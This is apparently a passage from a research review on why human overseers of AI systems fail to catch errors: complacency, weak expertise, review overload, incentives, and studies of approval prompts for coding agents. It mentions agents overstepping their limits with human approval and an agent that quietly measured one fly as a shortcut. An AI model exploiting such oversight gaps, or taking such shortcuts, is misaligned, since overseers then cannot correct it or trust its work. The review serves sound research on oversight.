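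Finally, the formula describes one person, and other safeguards can catch the errors she misses. If two radiologists with correction rates of 0.68 and 0.15 check the same outputs independently, together they correct 0.73 of the errors. If the careless one stops looking altogether, the pair still corrects 0.68, because the total falls to zero only when nobody else is checking.

### An operator who could see but was not watching

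On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle driven by Uber's experimental automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives an unusually precise account of what the operator could do and what she did.

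The operator had completed at least three weeks of training, including closed-course practice with motorised pedestrian dummies. She had also driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB ruled out her experience, her knowledge of the system and fatigue as factors in the crash. Streetlights lit the road and nothing blocked her view. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding, and the investigators thought this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or soften the impact.

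But a camera inside the vehicle showed that she spent 34% of the time the vehicle was moving looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the vehicle hit the pedestrian, looked up about one second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. In the model's terms, *d* and *a* were probably high, but *i* was zero when it mattered. Her average *i* over the trip was well above zero, but that didn't help because the hazard lasted only a few seconds.

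The NTSB described one long glance earlier in the trip as deliberate, and her distraction in general as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a reliable system too little. So although she knew how to look, it is unclear how much of her failure to do so was a choice.

Her record also bears on the dispute about people with zero motivation. Van Iddekinge and colleagues dismissed such cases because employees with no motivation tend to quit or get fired. This operator had worked for Uber for nine months without a reprimand, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, judging her on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. Someone can be a satisfactory employee in every visible way and put almost no effort into monitoring, because nothing happens when she looks away as long as the system works. Although Uber's managers seldom reviewed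 the in-car videos, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones between April 2017 and February 2018.

A single crash can show that a capable person's inspection sometimes drops to zero, but not how often, because investigators study the trips that end badly.

It also shows how much depends on other safeguards. Uber had removed several, so the outcome depended almost entirely on whether one person was looking. Until the autumn of 2017 each test vehicle carried a second person, who recorded the system's behaviour and could also have spotted a hazard. Uber also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's path and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Uber's own system delayed braking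 for one second after it detected the emergency, partly to let the operator take over, but did not alert her during that second.

### How often developers approve what coding agents ask

There is much more data on AI coding agents, which write software and take actions such as running commands or deleting files. Many of these agents ask for permission before they act, so the developer operating one must also oversee it.

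Developers approve nearly all requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic put the approval rate at 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and at 97% in a later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that nobody checked the requests, because most requests deserve approval. If one request in 100 is dangerous, a flawless reviewer approves 99%. A reviewer who stops 68% of the dangerous requests approves 99.3%, and one who stops 15% approves 99.8%, so the approval rate hardly distinguishes them. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they are willing to reject some proposals. But plans are easier to read than commands, and users may reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach, so the comparison doesn't show how closely they read commands.

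Users' settings are better evidence, because some of them turn off permission prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these prompts. In those sessions the inspection rate before actions happen is zero, or close to it, though the developer may still read the code afterwards. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reports partly to failures of user review. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31 the prompt was uninformative, for example a short, routine-looking command that ran a script with other commands hidden inside. A few reports had both problems.

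In those 31 cases, looking harder at the prompt would have helped little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line, which technical users can judge but other users typically can't. A user may therefore miss a danger because they lack capability or opportunity, even when they approve the command in half a second.

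Anthropic came closer to measuring *P* itself by planting errors. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands. They stopped about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

If the commands were as obvious as Anthropic says, most of the failure was probably in inspection. With the detection and action rates from the radiologist's example, a result of 13.6% implies an inspection rate of about 18%, and the drop from 17% to 5% implies that inspection fell from 22% to 7%. These figures depend on the assumed rates, since the study recorded only approvals and rejections. The decline over a session points to falling effort, because people don't forget what a dangerous command looks like after 50 prompts.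 However, each tester saw only one such command, so those who saw it late may have been the people who click fastest.

There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing these prompts with its auto mode, an automated check that blocks risky commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

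The same test gives some evidence of how well a person and a tool catch what the other misses. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. The testers stopped 15% of the commands it blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (5%) it let through. The calculation for two radiologists assumed that they miss different things, and here the human check added less than expected under that assumption.

Surveys suggest that how often developers inspect an agent's work depends on what they are inspecting. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. A single score for a developer's motivation would miss this difference. Skipping close review may sometimes be sensible, since many actions are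 harmless. But developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review *more* often than others did. Knowing about the danger evidently doesn't guarantee close review, though heavy users may simply hear of more incidents. The survey relied on volunteers' reports of their own behavior.

Wu and colleagues also cite usage records showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. These users may be watching the work as a whole instead of checking each prompt. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They likewise found that people move between setting limits in advance, watching the agent work and reviewing the result. Counting only the prompts people read would therefore underestimate how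 much they inspect. However, explicit approval doesn't prove that someone scrutinized the action. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, and they describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. In that experiment, a person had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped its limits.

### What would count against the multiplicative reading

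A fair test would vary both capability and motivation. Researchers would train some overseers and not others, give some of each group a strong reason to check, and count how many planted errors each of the four resulting groups corrects. If capability and motivation multiply, training should increase corrections more among motivated overseers than among unmotivated ones. If the increase is the same in both groups, the additive model fits better. If it is larger among the unmotivated, training probably makes up for low motivation, perhaps by making inspection easier. The researchers would also need to record which outputs people opened, to tell whether training had changed detection or inspection.

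They would have to count errors rather than compare percentage gains. In the radiologist's example, training raises the correction rate by 12.5% whether she inspects nine outputs in ten or two in ten. An analysis of the logarithm of the correction rate would therefore show no interaction, even though the multiplicative formula holds exactly.

The test would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a gain of 0.086 and one of 0.019, researchers would need about 1,200 planted errors in each of the four groups, or nearly 5,000 in all, and more if each overseer checked several. They would need fewer if one group hardly inspected anything and the training made a bigger difference to detection. No study found so far tests the interaction directly on overseers. Anthropic's experiment had 1,053 planted errors, slightly fewer than one group would need, and it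 varied neither the testers' skill nor their reasons to look.

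## What do overseers miss even when they try?

An overseer can inspect every output and still let faults through because she does not recognise them. Her inspection rate *i* in the last section's formula is then 1, so the result depends mostly on *d*, the chance that she detects a fault she has looked at. Low capability and poor opportunity both reduce *d*.

An overseer who tries but misses a fault may have lacked opportunity or capability. She lacked opportunity if she would have caught the fault with more time or a better view of the system's work. She lacked capability if she would still have missed it, but a more knowledgeable colleague with the same time and the same view of the work would have caught it. Experiments seldom make this comparison. Most researchers hire people, ask them to be careful and count their mistakes, so some of the mistakes below may be due to carelessness.

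### Not knowing enough to judge

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested how well people check facts in AI-written text. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict counted as the truth. Then 475 paid participants, recruited through the website Prolific, judged the sentences using their own web searches. The researchers had screened them for general competence but not for fact-checking skill, paid them by the hour, and asked them to put quality before quantity.

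Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. An AI fact-checker, which searched the web, selected quotes and reasoned to a verdict, was right 87.7% of the time. A majority vote among the people who judged the same sentence raised human accuracy only to 80.6%. A vote removes mistakes that only one or two people make, for example through a moment's inattention, but not mistakes that most people make. So most of the errors probably occurred because the sentences were hard to judge, although many raters could also have taken the same shortcut, such as trusting the first search result.

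People still did better than the AI on the sentences where it was least confident. The team ran the AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement between runs to measure its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human majority's answers for those 280 and the AI's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, slightly better than the AI alone. The team chose the 62% cut-off using the same data, which probably inflates the result a little.

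Jain and colleagues then tried nine kinds of AI help on low-confidence sentences, each with a separate group of about 70 people, while a tenth group worked without help. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences for the unassisted group and four of the assisted groups.

| What the raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
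| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. Only the search results with selected quotes significantly raised overall accuracy. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped people when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than chance. They also did significantly worse on the AI's mistakes when they saw its verdict with a confidence score, though not when they saw the verdict alone. People saw an on-screen warning that the AI could be wrong, and a bonus for accuracy did not significantly raise their overall accuracy.

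It is hard to tell whether the people misled by the AI lacked capability or motivation. They may have accepted its conclusion to save trouble, or they may have studied its reasoning and found it convincing because they didn't know enough to spot its flaws. But the comparison does show that opportunity matters, because people with similar skills used them better when they saw the evidence without the AI's conclusion.

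Practice also seems to have helped. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unassisted individuals were right on 82.7% of the full set, up from 75.1%, though some of the improvement may have come from weaker raters dropping out. The search results and quotes no longer made a significant difference, and the AI's full output, with verdicts and confidence scores, now lowered accuracy. The team's best result, an accuracy of 91.3%, came from letting people with search results and quotes decide the 280 sentences. Many of these people had taken part before, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the result.

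Adding people helped much less on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues) compared more than 420 Prolific participants with GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, on questions that covered expert knowledge, factual searches, long documents and detecting deception. On 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. The best method of using confidence to choose between the human and AI answers was right 69.3% of the time, but the study was far too small to detect such a small gain reliably.

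Choosing between the human and AI answers could have improved accuracy only a little, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Even a perfect way of choosing would have reached about 78%. On the deception tasks, the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. An organisation that sends only low-confidence outputs to its overseers would therefore miss much of the deception, however good the overseers were.

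How far people fell short of the AI depended on the subject. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the human majority scored 44.3% and the AI 68.2%. Few people could close that gap with a few hours of extra effort. But on Hidden Agenda, one of the deception tasks, people scored 83.3% and the AI 81.7%. People were better at noticing attempts to manipulate someone, while the AI was better at noticing technical threats. A single score for an overseer's general capability would hide these differences.

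Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, for the questions it was least confident about. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it had got wrong. So people mostly gained by adopting correct answers, which does little to help an overseer catch incorrect ones. All the participants were lay people, and specialists might do much better on questions in their own field.

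### Research that supports the wrong answer

An overseer who lacks knowledge can try to look things up. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies in which people checked an AI's answers to questions outside their expertise. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language few people know. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on three out of four. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

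In the first study, 192 people from Prolific answered four questions each, discussed them with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, and then answered them again. Their accuracy rose from 55%, barely better than guessing, to 71%. If they had copied the AI's answers, they would have scored 75%.

Half the participants had also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better than the others when the AI was wrong. The team had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

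Recchia's team examined the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer although the AI had originally chosen the wrong one. In 40 of them, the participant had drawn out contradictions, pieced together the right answer from the AI's replies, or both. In another 20, the AI had argued for the right answer this time. Looking for contradictions is useful, but Recchia and colleagues point out that it would fail against an AI that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

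The first study also tested motivation, though weakly. Half the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus, and they were no more accurate than the rest. But they would earn it only if GPT-3.5, imitating their way of questioning, improved by at least ten percentage points on 72 similar questions, and nobody earned it. Because the bonus did not depend on participants' own answers, it gave them little reason to take more care, and the result is almost no evidence about whether motivation matters.

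The second study gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each one, they read an answer by GPT-4, a stronger model, then aimed to spend about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. Those with the list averaged 73% accuracy and the others 74%, which was not a significant difference. After up to 16 hours of research each, participants were on average no more accurate than someone who accepted every AI answer, although some individuals did better. The quality of the AI-written questions was part of the reason, since experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to help.

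The participants reported their confidence before they saw the AI's answer, after they read it, and after their research. On average, the research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened among the 39 people in the second wave of the study, who earned $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident in the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. For example, a lawyer might confirm that the AI cited a real case and described it accurately, but not notice that the case doesn't apply to the dispute.

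Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, is a plausible explanation but not the only one. The web pages people found may also have been misleading. The research and the AI's answers were of some use, because people moved towards the AI's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues had only ten people do the same research without seeing the AI's answer, and those ten averaged 73%. A larger group would help to separate bias from misleading evidence.

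That small group's results do suggest that opportunity was not the main obstacle. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88% using only web searches, higher than all 106 people in the main study, so the information was available to someone who knew how to find and interpret it. Two others scored 50% and 58%. Lack of time was probably not the main obstacle either, because participants in the second wave could spend more than 20 minutes on a question and few did, even with $15 at stake.

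If doing research can make people more confident in a wrong answer, an employer can't assume that inspecting more outputs, or spending longer on each, will catch more errors. An overseer who checks only whether an output's claims have some support may approve a faulty output with more confidence than a colleague who never opened it.

### Losing the skill to check

Relying on an AI system can also weaken an overseer's ability to check it. A radiologist learns to recognise small bleeds by reading scans, committing herself to a finding, and later discovering whether she was right. If an AI tool reads every scan first and she only confirms its findings, she gets less of this practice. She may not notice that she is getting worse, because the tool catches most of what she would now miss. Her decline matters when the tool is wrong, because the hospital then depends on her to catch the error. A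 newcomer who has always worked with the tool may never acquire the skill.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool to mark suspected polyps on the live video. Doctors then used the tool in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those in the three months after.

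Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 examinations afterwards. The difference is 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients were equally likely to have adenomas in both periods, doctors were about a fifth less likely afterwards to find one in a patient who had any.

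However, the study was observational, so it can't establish that the AI caused the decline. The two periods involved different patients, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool. Workloads or the way patients were chosen for examination without AI may also have changed. Because nobody knew how many adenomas the patients had, the detection rate is only an indirect measure of how many the doctors missed.

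Even if the AI did cause the decline, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched the screen less actively without the tool's marks, which they had grown used to. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built over years. A reminder to search might quickly reverse a drop in effort, whereas lost skill would take practice to restore. The detection rates don't distinguish lost skill from reduced effort. They also don't directly measure oversight, because the doctors were working without the AI rather than checking its findings.

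Outside medicine, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that sustained reliance on AI can erode programmers' ability to evaluate and debug code. The fact-checkers in Jain's experiments improved over successive rounds, which fits the idea that people acquire or keep the skill to check through practice, though it doesn't show that relying on AI would have made them worse.

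### More work than reviewers can read

He and colleagues studied a limit of opportunity. They followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity by counting merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague usually reviews before the developers merge it into the product.

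Output per developer had roughly doubled by April 2026. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request had also grown from 35 to 61 lines.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
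| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. This is consistent with reviewers having a fixed amount of time for careful reading and approving the rest without it. But some reviewers may have read carefully and found nothing to say, and the records can't show how much of the change came from lack of time and how much from greater trust in the automated reviewer.

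It is also unclear whether more faults escaped. If they had, developers would probably have had to undo more changes, but the share of pull requests that reversed earlier work fell slightly. After merging AI-written code, developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects and problems that make code harder to maintain. The automated reviews may have caught some of the faults that people no longer looked for.

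This happened at one company, which had no limit on its spending on AI tools, and it has not happened everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use received a formal human review, the same as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so it may have come from a few people who submitted many pull requests.

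Using AI for code review saves some reading but gives reviewers more to check. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 89% checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid. These results do not support the idea that AI review eliminates the problem of volume.

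Training might help reviewers read faster, but they wouldn't keep up for long if the amount of code kept doubling. The employer would have to provide more reviewers or accept fewer changes.

### Faults that the output does not show

Some faults are invisible in the finished product, so an overseer who studies it closely will still miss them. Passi and Singh describe several from their fieldwork at the computational biology laboratory, where scientists examined the agents' work afterwards instead of supervising it live. These scientists had more time and expertise than most overseers would have.

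One task used video of fruit flies exposed to a light that switched on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, and then average across the flies. Its results were within the accepted margin, and at first the scientists thought it had succeeded. When they examined its procedure, they found that it had measured only one fly and treated it as representative of the group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed. On another set of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

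In that case, the scientists knew enough to recognise the fault but couldn't see it in the output. They needed access to the agent's steps, which is a matter of opportunity. But a complete record can overwhelm people. Passi and Singh give the example of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which had to name the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. An overseer reading at 240 words a minute would need half an hour to read them, probably longer than it would take to look up the birthplaces. Asking the agent to explain itself is no substitute, since its explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

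Ryo, the project's lead researcher, used a simpler check when an agent had to decide when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over time. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the lines did not alternate, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. He could see this at a glance, without reading the agent's log.

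The simple plot is useful only to someone who knows how a fly walks, and even then it did not reveal every error. Indexing starts at zero in Python and at one in MATLAB, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The program still runs and the lines on the plot still alternate, but each label describes the wrong frame. To catch this, an overseer has to know that the mistake is possible and compare the labels with the original video.

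## Why do overseers stop checking when the AI is usually right?

An overseer who can recognise an AI's errors still has to decide whether to look for them. Checking takes time and attention, and the better the AI is, the less often the overseer finds an error. If errors are rare enough, an overseer who cares only about her pay does better to approve everything without reading it.

Suppose a check costs the overseer *c*, meaning the dollar value she puts on the time and trouble (not the response criterion, which has the same letter). The AI errs in a share *q* of cases, and a check finds an error with chance *d*. Her employer pays her *w* per case and withholds it only when an error escapes and someone discovers it. If every escaped error comes to light, checking raises her expected pay by *q* × *d* × *w*, so it is worth her while only if

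$$w > \frac{c}{q \times d}$$

An employer could instead pay her a bonus for each error she catches. The bonus has to exceed the same amount, but the employer pays it far less often. With *c* = $2 and *d* = 0.8, the figures are:

| AI error rate | Pay per case, withheld after an escaped error | Bonus per error caught | Average cost of the bonus per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $25 | $25 | $2 |
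| 1% | $250 | $250 | $2 |
| 0.1% | $2,500 | $2,500 | $2 |

If only half of the escaped errors come to light, the pay per case has to double to keep an overseer checking. It also has to double if her checks find 40% of errors instead of 80%, because each check is then half as likely to catch an error. Training can therefore increase overseers' effort as well as their skill, even if it doesn't make them read faster.

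The bonus rewards needless flagging. At a 0.1% error rate, an overseer who flags every output unread earns $2,500 once in a thousand cases on average, or $2.50 per case for no work. An honest checker averages $2 per case, which only offsets the effort of checking. A $3 fine for each false alarm would make blind flagging unprofitable, but the overseer would still gain by flagging any output she thought had more than about a 0.12% chance of being wrong, and someone would have to examine all those flags.

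### The contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, use the term "human-AI contracting paradox" for the rising pay needed to keep overseers vigilant. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) describes and generalises this paradox. The paradox's central assumption is that the employer can't see how much effort the overseer makes and pays according to the accuracy of the results. When the AI is nearly always right, a rational overseer can take credit for its accuracy while doing almost nothing.

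In Yin and colleagues' model, the overseer can choose any level of effort, whereas in the sketch above she either checks or doesn't. Each increase in effort is at least as burdensome as the last and raises her chance of correcting an error by no more than the last did. She knows the AI's error rate, *q*, and the employer sees only whether the final output is right. If pay rises linearly with accuracy and she is indifferent to risk, the expected pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*q*. Likewise, in the table, pay must rise a hundredfold when errors fall a hundredfold. Bastani and Cachon's results are a special case of this theorem.

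More elaborate pay rules do not solve the problem. Yin and colleagues allow for spot checks, rewards for overall accuracy and comparisons with coworkers' answers, and prove that the required pay still grows without limit as the AI's error rate, *q*, approaches zero. However, the growth they prove is much slower. For someone indifferent to risk, the minimum pay rises with the logarithm of 1/*q*, which only triples as the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%. This is a lower bound, so the required pay may rise faster.

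The number of cases on which the employer judges the overseer also matters. Suppose the AI errs in 0.1% of cases, and the employer pays a single prize if no error escapes in a run of 5,000 cases. An overseer who checks everything has a 37% chance of winning, compared with less than 1% for one who checks nothing. A prize of about $27,700 would make checking worthwhile and would cost the employer an average of $2.04 a case. But the employer would have to discover every escaped error, and a diligent overseer would go unpaid for 63% of runs through bad luck. Few people would accept those terms without a large premium for the risk. The paradox is therefore most severe when the employer has to judge people on short records.

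The theorem doesn't apply to a bonus per caught error, because that bonus depends on what the AI got wrong as well as on whether the final output was right. Yin and colleagues base their remedy on such a bonus, paid only for errors the employer has planted.

An employer facing these costs may reasonably give up on oversight. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Wharton's online magazine, firms may put off adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept its failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Using an earlier model, in the 2020 paper *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans found that an employer who wants effort from a person is more likely to let that person decide and to invest less in the AI's reliability.

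If attentive overseers catch 80% of errors, choosing a worse AI to keep them attentive lets fewer errors through only if that AI errs less than five times as often as a better one that nobody checks. For example, if the worse AI errs in 10% of cases, errors remain in 2% of cases after checking, whereas a better AI that errs in 0.1% of cases leaves errors in only 0.1% without any checking.

Knowledge at Wharton also recommends AI with predictable weaknesses, which is a more promising idea. If an AI errs in 1% of cases and the errors could be anywhere, checking is worth the overseer's while only if the reward is $250 for every case. If all the errors fall within a recognisable tenth of the cases, the error rate there is 10%, so a reward of $25 for each of those cases is enough and the rest need no checking.

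### Would a conscientious person stop?

Many people check because they care about the work, and the calculation can partly account for this. Suppose a radiologist would mind missing a bleed as much as losing $10,000. With the same costs as before, she checks without any reward from the hospital until the tool's error rate falls below one in 4,000. Below that rate, checking is so unlikely to help a patient that her concern for patients no longer justifies the effort.

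Unlike a desire for good outcomes, a sense of duty gives people a reason to check that doesn't weaken as the AI improves. A radiologist who considers it dishonest to sign a report on a scan she hasn't read has a reason to read it whether or not she expects to find anything. An employer who wants people to keep checking a very reliable AI therefore needs people who feel bound to check. Knowledge at Wharton maintains that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. This may be true, but a model of people who work for pay can't prove it. Still, the case of Uber's test operator is a reason for caution about relying on duty, since her managers had rewarded her partly for professionalism.

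Conscientious people may also become a smaller share of those doing the checking. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models academic peer review, in which volunteers can either evaluate a paper or submit an AI-written report. In the model, conscientious reviewers find effort less burdensome. While AI reports are unconvincing, only conscientious people accept invitations to review, and all of them do the work. Once AI reports become plausible enough, everyone accepts, and the less conscientious submit AI reports. Average effort drops suddenly, even though the conscientious reviewers are still reading papers. If AI reports improve further, some of the conscientious reviewers stop too.

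In this theory of unpaid reviewing, AI capability means the ability to produce a convincing report, not accuracy in finding faults. A similar change in who takes the job could still happen in oversight. If a company needs many more reviewers and can't tell careful approvals from careless ones, the job will appeal most to people who don't intend to check.

One person's effort can also drop suddenly. In one version of the model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), a person makes a full effort until the AI's reliability passes a threshold, then abruptly cuts back, so productivity falls even though the AI has improved. The threshold is where the chance that the AI fails, multiplied by the benefit of effort, no longer outweighs the burden of effort. This is another form of the condition for checking given above. In a large workforce, the decline would probably look gradual because people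 differ in how much they dislike checking and how much they care.

### What experiments show about effort

People make less effort when an AI seems sure of its answer, but they don't necessarily defer to it. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky ran an online experiment in which paid participants judged whether statements were true. Participants saw an estimate, from an AI system based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, of the probability that each statement was true. These estimates were calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the statements given a 95% probability were true.

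Participants put less effort into statements on which the AI was confident. Yet on those statements they were right significantly less often than if they had agreed with the AI every time. They gave its predictions too little weight, almost entirely because they trusted their own judgment too much, not because they underrated the AI. At least 7.7% of their wrong answers came from mistakes in combining what they knew with what the AI showed them.

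The loss of effort made participants' own judgments only slightly less precise. Agarwal and colleagues found that whenever a person made the decision in their task, it was best to show them the AI's full assessment. Athey's group and others had argued instead that an employer might do well to hide part of the assessment to keep people working. The most accurate arrangement left the cases where the AI was confident to the AI and gave people the uncertain ones, though people did about as well on those without seeing the AI's assessment.

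Participants may have spent their effort sensibly, since a calibrated AI makes few errors when it is confident. But the experiment counted all mistakes equally. In a hospital, a rare mistake on a scan that the tool labels clear with high confidence could do more harm than many mistakes on doubtful scans. The results also depend on the AI available. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the best arrangement would still send a substantial share of statements to people but be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

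An earlier experiment found a much larger negative effect. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua used a formal model to predict that a better AI could lead to worse joint results, because people would have less reason to stay attentive. He tested this on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés. They had to assess the applicants' mathematical ability (Collins, *Human-AI collaboration*, 2024). The data came from an international test of adult skills, so he could compare the recruiters' judgments with real scores.

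According to Big Think, recruiters with the better AI did worse than recruiters with the poorer one. They spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed the AI's recommendations blindly and did not improve over time, while those with the poorer AI were more alert and grew more skilled. Agreeing more often with a better AI is reasonable, so the recruiters' shorter reviews and worse decisions are stronger evidence of carelessness than their agreement with the AI.

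The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why Dell'Acqua's recruiters lost so much more than the fact-checkers did. The fact-checkers may have lost less because they saw a probability for each statement and could use it to decide where effort was worthwhile. It is also unclear how far either result applies to AI that hardly ever errs. GPT-4o was often unsure about the statements, so the fact-checkers regularly met cases where their help was needed.

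Reliance can also build up over time. Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that people in his research came to rely more on AI assistance when it gave direct answers than when it supported their deliberation. When the AI later gave incorrect guidance, they were less able to notice even obvious errors. A reliable system could therefore leave its overseers badly prepared to catch its failures.

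### How long a sensible person would go on checking

The incentive models above are mostly about whether people check at all. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, asks how long they should keep checking. In his model, an AI's draft contains at most one error that matters. If there is one, a person who searches steadily takes κ minutes on average to find it and *R* minutes to repair it. An error that escapes takes up *L* minutes of someone's time later. The person knows the AI's error rate *q* and wants to minimise the total time lost, including to escaped errors.

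As she searches without finding anything, it becomes less likely that the draft contains an error she has missed. Another minute of checking is worthwhile until the chance of an undetected error falls to

$$q^{\dagger} = \frac{\kappa}{L - R}$$

If the AI's error rate *q* is already below the threshold *q*†, the overseer shouldn't check at all. Otherwise she should check for κ ln(*q*/*q*†) minutes, where κ is the average time it takes to find an error. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and an escaped error does as much harm as losing 600 minutes, so *q*† is about 0.85%.

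| AI error rate | Checking time per draft | Share of drafts with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

As the AI's error rate falls from 30% to 1%, she saves 17 minutes per draft, but just as many errors escape because she uses the whole improvement to work faster. The exact pattern depends on how quickly people find errors, and Lijo shows that under other assumptions the escape rate gradually changes as the AI improves. Still, under the model, checking less can be the right response to a better AI, so a fall in checking time is not by itself a sign of neglect.

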